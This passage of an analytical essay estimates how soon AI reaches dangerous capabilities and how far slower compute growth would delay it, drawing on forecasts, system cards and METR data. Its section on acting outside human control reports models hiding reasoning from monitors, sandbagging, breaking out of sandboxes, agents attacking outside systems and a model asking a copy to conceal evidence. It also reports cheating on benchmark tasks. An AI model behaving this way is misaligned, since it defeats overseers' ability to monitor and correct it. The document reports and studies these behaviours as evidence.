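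Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall forecast of about a 20% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. That is later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet, since it doesn't require physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person. Perhaps LEAP's experts were allowing for wars, laws and shortages that AI Impacts' respondents had to ignore. But the two surveys asked different people, and LEAP's experts were forecasting when their colleagues would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be years after it did. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported an earlier question of this type as a plain probability, and corrected it after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out.

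In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from late 2025, the median expert expected the capacity of the world's very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. That is much slower than the growth of training compute, but these experts were not expecting construction to stop. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but left the answers out of its published highlights.

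In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also pointed to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to begin in August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that governments have less need to act when companies restrain themselves, and that they usually regulate how a product is used rather than whether it can be released. A US order in June 2026 that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models didn't count as a restriction on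 initial release, because the models were already on the market.

This forecast is that governments will intervene, which would not necessarily slow AI progress. A company can still train its next model while a release is held back. At most, a ban on releases would reduce the revenue that pays for further training.

### Multiplying the obstacles

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most pessimistic detailed forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance at between about 10% and 45%. Neither is a sceptic about AI in general, and Sanders worked at OpenAI. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that is in use on a large scale. They list ten things that must happen by 2043, estimate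 the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities.

| What must happen by 2043 | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
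| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

No single step's probability is very surprising, and only two or three look harsh. The overall probability is tiny because there are ten steps. Even if each had a 90% chance, the product would be only 35%. For an even chance overall, each would need about 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that this kind of framework is almost bound to produce low odds, and they invite readers to put in their own numbers.

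Slowdowns lower the estimate less than the first four rows do. Those rows cover whether the technology can exist at a useful price, and they alone bring the figure down to 2.3%. If those four were certain, the remaining obstacles would leave a 17% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Counting only chips and power, regulation and depression, the chance of getting past all three is 31%, which leaves a 69% chance, on these estimates, that at least one of them would delay AGI beyond 2043. This is a serious argument that obstacles will hold AGI back, and I think it's more relevant here than the famous 0.4%.

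The arithmetic is sound if each probability assumes success in all the rows above it. Such probabilities are hard to estimate because the steps share causes. Suppose there's a 50% chance that AGI needs little compute. If it does, running it cheaply and making enough chips for it each have a 90% chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the chance that both succeed is 41%, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

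Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this mistake and say they avoided it. For instance, they assume that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories and power plants far faster than today's. They also point out that the dependence can work the other way, since governments have more reason to regulate as AGI gets closer. But their biggest uncertainty about chips and power is how much compute AGI will need, which also largely determines their 16% estimate for running costs. If the running-cost step is met, AGI probably needs little compute, so their 46% estimate for chips looks low.

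They also deny leaving out alternative routes, arguing that their steps are too general to assume any particular technology. This argument is weaker for some steps than others. For example, it may not be necessary for AGI to learn faster than humans, because a company can train one system slowly and then copy it.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* bases its 16% estimate on a comparison with the brain, which it estimates performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. It estimates that AGI will probably need within a factor of 10,000 of that, in either direction. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that by this reasoning, replicating the human visual cortex should take millions of times more compute than anyone has ever used, yet AI can already match human performance. This is a strong objection to using the brain as a guide, but replacing 16% with 60% would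 raise the paper's final probability of transformative AGI by 2043 only to 1.5%.

Events since 2023 have weakened parts of the argument and supported others. Algorithms have improved faster than most people expected, and the large revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic give investors less reason to doubt that AI will make money. But governments have begun to intervene, much as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted. The deadline is still sixteen years away, so nothing has refuted the forecast.

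The bigger problem is that AI could become dangerous without meeting Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition of transformative AGI, as they acknowledge. An AI that could carry out a single catastrophic act, such as releasing an engineered virus, would be dangerous even if it cost more than $25 an hour or couldn't do other jobs. They also think transformative AGI is much more likely after 2043, so even if they're right, the obstacles would delay it rather than halt it.

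### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, though people usually accuse them of overestimating it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, made a higher forecast than most, predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

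The error arose partly because AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. Many of the forecasts therefore assumed a rate halfway between the old one and the new one, which amounted to predicting a slowdown that didn't happen.

Other forecasts failed in the same direction:

- **Coding:** in late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. As the Forecasting Research Institute reports, GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so this means five correct answers, but the forecast was still about five years out.
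- **Longer tasks:** in spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos before the survey had even closed.
- **Mathematics:** in December 2024 the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. As Todd notes, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.
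- **Revenue:** superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. According to Todd, they had passed $100 billion by July.

CSET wrongly expected growth in training compute to end soon, and Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Knowing the field doesn't seem to make forecasts much more accurate. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters in that tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, though these also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear war.

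Forecasters have erred in both directions. Grace and colleagues report that researchers in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario from AI Futures Project in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.

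This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI will soon slow down by itself. It's weaker evidence about the effects of shortages and laws, because most of the scored forecasts concern test results over a year or two, when money and chips were plentiful. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow progress unless automated AI research makes up for it.

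In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as fully automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. If the new date is right, a slowdown has about eighteen months to take effect before AI can do much of the work of improving itself.

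## How close AI systems are to dangerous capabilities

How soon a slowdown would have to come depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that one of its models had passed the company's highest threshold for hacking. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported a model passing the equivalent threshold for designing new biological weapons, and the evidence on AI escaping human control is harder to interpret.

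Most of this evidence comes from tests that developers run, or let outsiders run, before releasing a model. Developers then describe the tests in a document called a system card. Each company defines capability thresholds in advance and promises extra precautions if a model crosses one. A model can cross a threshold without having harmed anyone.

### Biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

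In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, along with Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the biology results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours for a difficult research task, and 27 of 32 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model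 was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It seems to save experts a lot of time without replacing their judgement.

Anthropic therefore decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody knows what score would have changed the company's mind. This is a fair complaint. The scores are rising, but the deadline for a slowdown is hard to set because Anthropic hasn't published the threshold.

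OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, as High for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below Critical. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in ability. More worryingly, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

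### Hacking

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models High. In August 2026 it announced that it could no longer rule out Critical, and on 3 September its *Safety overview* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach that threshold.

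Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular found that the new model could also discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. However, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

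Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't interrupted. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from June, never succeeded. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that AISI had expected the defences to last at least several months.

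The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. A setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, although without login details. The safeguards were off, the network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, and no security staff were watching for intruders. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks that many real company networks are less well protected than this one, and AISI suspects that its results understate what the models can do.

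Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached the company's upper threshold for hacking. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, so it has substantial hacking ability. But Anthropic's threshold requires a model to run entire operations by itself, invent new attack tools and keep its foothold as defenders respond. A model could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Anthropic's, so the two companies' assessments don't necessarily conflict.

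### Acting outside human control

To escape human control, an AI model would need both the ability to evade oversight and a tendency to do so. In a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) considered ability the more important limit for current models. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. To do that, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

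AI systems are getting better at some dangerous capabilities. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. OpenAI hadn't seen the model hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and most of these results come from tests in which testers told it to evade the monitors. In November, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests.

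There were also real incidents in 2026:

- AI agents left their test environments and attacked systems belonging to Australia's health ministry, UNIAN reports.
- Agents also attacked the web portals of US government agencies.
- OpenAI told METR about attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

These incidents show that AI agents sometimes break out of their limits, which is far short of humanity losing control of them.

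Anthropic tests how often models break out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. It gives them more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks are impossible without breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better in the November results because Anthropic trained them well, or because they recognised that they were being tested. They voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. In June, METR warned that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Anthropic also uses internal monitoring and outside testers, and rates the risk from misalignment as low.

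### How fast AI is improving

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so success on harder tests counts for more. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The top score a year earlier was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, so the gain over that year was about 20 points.

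A single benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. The index can postpone this problem only as long as people write harder tests to add to it. The index also gives the most weight to skills that benchmarks can test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, with reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) improving two to three times as fast as others. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

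METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI has a 50% chance of success (or 80%, for a stricter measure). According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon reflects how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI can work alone.

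According to Lee, AI models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete measured by how long a person would take, grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If that continues for another year, the horizon will be about ten working weeks.

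Until November, METR's tasks were too easy for the best models, so it considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. As of January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden answers. METR's estimate for it was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither number. The November update added much longer tasks.

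METR also added tasks that need judgement, and AI did much worse on those. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap is larger in everyday work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their own AI agents could do with 80% reliability. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, 33 to 41 times shorter than estimates based on benchmarks. Part of the difference exists because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own researchers know it well. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than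 the benchmark trend implies.

Still, AI is improving fast at real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

How soon AI becomes dangerous at a task depends partly on how easily the work can be checked. Hacking is easy to check because an attack either gets in or it doesn't, so developers can train models on it by trial and error. That may be why it was the first danger to reach OpenAI's top level. Designing a new weapon requires judgement about ideas that are slow to test, so AI will probably take longer to master it than benchmark trends suggest.

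### Has AI already crossed the line?

People who think AI already has dangerous capabilities are mostly referring to particular thresholds. OpenAI itself rates the threshold for hacking as crossed. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which is met if AI doubles the company's pace of progress, is disputed. Anthropic estimated that Mythos 5.2 multiplied that pace by 1.88 (95% range 1.62 to 2.28) and decided that the model fell short. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November 2026 that the threshold already looked crossed, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. thezvi agrees, and notes that Anthropic itself declared the threshold met the day after the release, though on the basis of expected future models.

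Others think the serious danger is still ahead. In November METR judged it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. Naam argued the same month that real-world data contradict forecasts of imminent superintelligence. In May 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar case about an earlier Mythos model in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objected that succeeding at tasks half the time is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that nothing showed the model to be an important step towards broad superintelligence. The first objection has since become somewhat weaker for hacking, where AISI recorded 12 successes in 12 runs. An attacker can also often keep trying after several failures.

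Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Axios lists guesses of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, among others. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses. They also concern what AI may eventually do, so they don't establish how capable a system must be to be dangerous. Someone can give a high figure and still consider today's models fairly safe.

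Much of the disagreement disappears when each danger is considered separately. AI can already break into weakly defended networks and give some help with known biological weapons, so a slowdown would come too late to prevent those capabilities. It could still come before AI can replace expert weapon designers or escape human control. Nobody can reliably predict when either will happen, but the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every few months, so it would be unwise to assume that many years remain for a slowdown to take effect.

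### How quickly a capability spreads

Even for hacking, a slowdown could in principle come before the ability is freely available. OpenAI and Anthropic can block dangerous requests and restrict their strongest hacking tools to vetted customers. They can't control who uses an open-weight model of similar ability once somebody publishes it, because anyone can download it, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards.

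Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025 allow an estimate of the delay. The table compares four closed models with the first open-weight model to match or beat each one.

| Closed model | Score | Released | First open-weight model to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview | 135.2 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
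| o1 | 142.3 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 months |
| o3 | 146.8 | April 2025 | None by mid-December 2025 | At least 8 months |

These delays are approximate, since most scores have a margin of error of several points. General scores also don't measure hacking ability, and open-weight developers may be further behind at hacking or may deliberately not train for it. But if a delay of four to eight months applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between January and May 2027.

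Slowing only the leading companies wouldn't prevent this, because the developers trailing them need only reach a level that others have already reached. Those developers would also have to slow down within months.

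## Models of how far slower growth in computing power would delay AI

The effect of a slowdown depends on its size as well as its timing. Two mathematical models estimate how long having less computing power would delay AI. Whitfill and colleagues modelled compute that keeps growing, but more slowly (the proportional model). A 2026 analysis, adapted from AI Futures Project's forecasting model, covers a developer that suddenly and permanently loses nine tenths of its research compute (the tenfold-cut model). Both give delays of years, and progress does not stop completely in either.

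### The proportional model

The proportional model starts from METR's original seven-month doubling time for the time horizon, published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute (training compute plus experiment compute) from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. It had also grown exponentially between 2018 and 2025, at nearly the same rate. Two lines that rise together don't prove that one causes the other, so the proportional model supplies a mechanism. It needs these symbols:

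- Y is the time horizon at 50% reliability.
- C is training compute.
- E is experiment compute.
- A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute.
- λ measures how strongly research output responds to experiment compute.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

The time horizon depends on effective compute through some function F:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments:

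growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

More experiments raise the numerator of this fraction, and every improvement already made raises the denominator. If experiment compute grows steadily, the two soon grow at the same rate, and algorithms then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that compute is growing fast enough for this adjustment to be half complete within months.

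The last ingredient is γ, the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth rates of multiplied quantities add up, so:

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, this becomes:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95 at OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much training compute would multiply the time horizon by 2.8 if the algorithms stayed the same. Ten times as much of both kinds of compute would multiply it by 7.7 once the algorithms had improved in response.

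The result depends on whether γ is constant. If it is, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The argument that γ is constant is indirect, because it relies on the time horizon and compute both having grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which could not have happened in this model if γ had been changing.

For an AI that can do 8-hour tasks to reach tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, the length of task it can do must double about 4.4 times. At seven months per doubling, that takes 31 months. If compute grows 2-fold a year instead of 4-fold, which is half the exponential rate, each doubling takes 14 months and the same progress takes 61 months, a delay of two and a half years.

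### Researchers, human and otherwise

Whitfill and colleagues leave people out of their research equation and treat experiment compute as the only limit on algorithmic progress, partly because this keeps the mathematics simple. Because of this assumption, their model excludes a software intelligence explosion.

They also added labour to the model, which hardly changed the result. An estimate for OpenAI gives labour about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third, but OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth would therefore still reduce horizon growth by roughly 45%, compared with 50% in the main model.

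The answer changes more if AI agents count as labour. Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and the effective research workforce, including agents, grows 10-fold. Under the same formula, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only about 28%. The proportional result is therefore fairly reliable if humans do the research, but much less so if AI agents do much of it, as AI companies intend.

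Developers could also soften a shortage by moving compute between uses. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that a company short of chips could keep its training runs growing 5-fold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of its compute. If training takes 10% of research compute, raising its share to 20% doubles training compute and reduces the compute for experiments by only a ninth. With the values above, this eventually lengthens the time horizon by about 30%, or less than three months of progress at the old pace. A company can't do this many times, and each time it has less compute left for the experiments that improve its algorithms.

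### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line, with the same slope for both families. The time horizons are rough, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of them from ordinary benchmark scores and ran the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does.

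They fitted a single slope to all 30 points, letting each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (a "shared-slope R²" of 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which was too little for the largest model. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

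The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it supports only half of the model. Because the test holds algorithms fixed, it can't show that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, which supplies nearly half of the growth on the values above. Two families are also a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

The flattening may also be real. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the line to curve, the fit improved again, to 0.972, with γ falling as compute rises. If γ does fall, a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI more, because each further step in ability would take more compute. In the forecast below, one-week tasks would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

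The unit of measurement is another source of doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks of 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1. Some of the growth in time horizons that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to compute may therefore reflect the easy stretch, and additional compute may lengthen time horizons less from now on than it did before. Outside that stretch, however, Fithian's curve is close to the straight line that METR assumes.

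### Forecasts from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which The Information had reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues and that the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing as before.

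With slower growth in computing power, AI would first complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for 80% reliability because AI reaches it later, after more years of slow growth. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason. A gradual slowdown therefore delays the nearest capabilities least, even though those are the most urgent to prevent.

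### What has happened since

These forecasts assumed a pace that is already out of date. In its January 2026 revision, METR still found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Its November estimate of 3.6 months is also about half the old figure.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 214 minutes by METR's revised estimate. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is roughly 40 hours, a working week, which is about three and a half doublings longer. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, AI would have reached 40 hours around September 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached it about a year earlier.

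The following table starts from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and calculates when one-month tasks would arrive at 50% reliability.

| Pace from September 2026 | Doubling time | One-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 3.6 months | April 2027 |
| Current pace halved, or the 2019–2025 pace | About 7 months | November 2027 |
| 2019–2025 pace halved | 14 months | Early 2029 |

Even the slowest row gives a date four years earlier than the 2033 forecast. The table shows that the same proportional slowdown gains less time when AI is progressing faster. Halving the current pace delays one-month tasks by only about seven months.

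Measurement errors make little difference here. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would shift the table's dates by about four months at the current pace and eight at the older one. But the dates apply only to tidy benchmark tasks, and the gap Naam found in everyday research is much larger than these errors.

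This doesn't test the effect of the compute slowdown, since OpenAI's plans didn't imply one until about 2028, but it does undermine the forecast's reasoning. For compute alone to explain a doubling time of 3.6 months, research compute would have to be growing about 15-fold a year instead of 4-fold, but training compute has grown only about 5-fold a year. The argument for a constant γ also relied on steady growth in the time horizon. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but the trend has since become steeper.

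One possible explanation is that developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning, in which case the extra speed should fade once that spending takes up a large share of the budget. Another is that AI is helping with the research. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR's 95% confidence interval for the recent speedup at Anthropic is 1.5-fold to 2.8-fold. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI's help accounts for about 80% of that speedup.

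This counts against the proportional model, in which AI labour has no effect, but it isn't conclusive. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause, and experiment compute matters almost as much in the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%.

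In a survey described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. That implies the agents make some difference to research, but the typical researcher would still rather lose them than half the compute.

### If compute stopped growing altogether

In the research equation, a fixed amount of experiment compute keeps producing improvements, each harder to find than the last, so progress continues even if compute stops growing. The proportional rule gives a pace of zero in that case, but it describes only the pace at which progress eventually settles.

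If algorithms are improving 3.5-fold a year when the freeze begins (the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their own data) and β is 1, the next 3.5-fold improvement takes two years, the one after that seven, and the third about 24. AI's time horizon would then take nine years to grow from 8 hours to 25, compared with less than one year at the old pace. If β is 0.5, it would take four years.

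In the proportional model, a permanent freeze in computing power slows AI progress almost to a halt but never stops it completely. Of these calculations, this result most strongly supports the idea that a hardware limit could stop AI progress, but it holds only if AI does not do the research.

### A tenfold cut: stocks and flows

The tenfold-cut model combines a freeze on compute with a 90% cut. The cut applies equally to the compute the developer uses for experiments, for running AI research agents and for training.

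Many models of AI progress have a problem that is easy to miss when computing power changes gradually but becomes clear when it is cut suddenly. They multiply a stock of training compute (all the operations a developer has ever spent on training) by today's algorithmic efficiency. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and the economy, uses a stock of effective compute of this kind. But losing chips reduces a flow, the number of operations the developer can spend each year from then on.

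Imagine a company that has spent 100 units of compute on training so far and spends another 100 a year. It loses 90% of its chips, and over the next year its algorithms become four times as efficient. There are three ways to calculate its position at the end of the year:

- **Cut the stock.** Treat the company as if it had only ever spent 10 units. Its best AI becomes far worse overnight, which is absurd, because the company still has the finished model. This overstates the slowdown.
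- **Keep the stock and multiply.** The total rises from 100 to 110 units, and multiplying by four gives 440. But this credits the first 100 units with algorithms that didn't exist when the company spent them, so it understates the slowdown.
- **Add up the flow.** Each new unit counts at the efficiency of the day on which the company spends it. The 10 new units are worth about 22, for a total of 122.

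The tenfold-cut model uses the last method. A better algorithm makes future training more valuable, but the company still needs compute to train an AI with it.

### Deriving the sixfold slowdown

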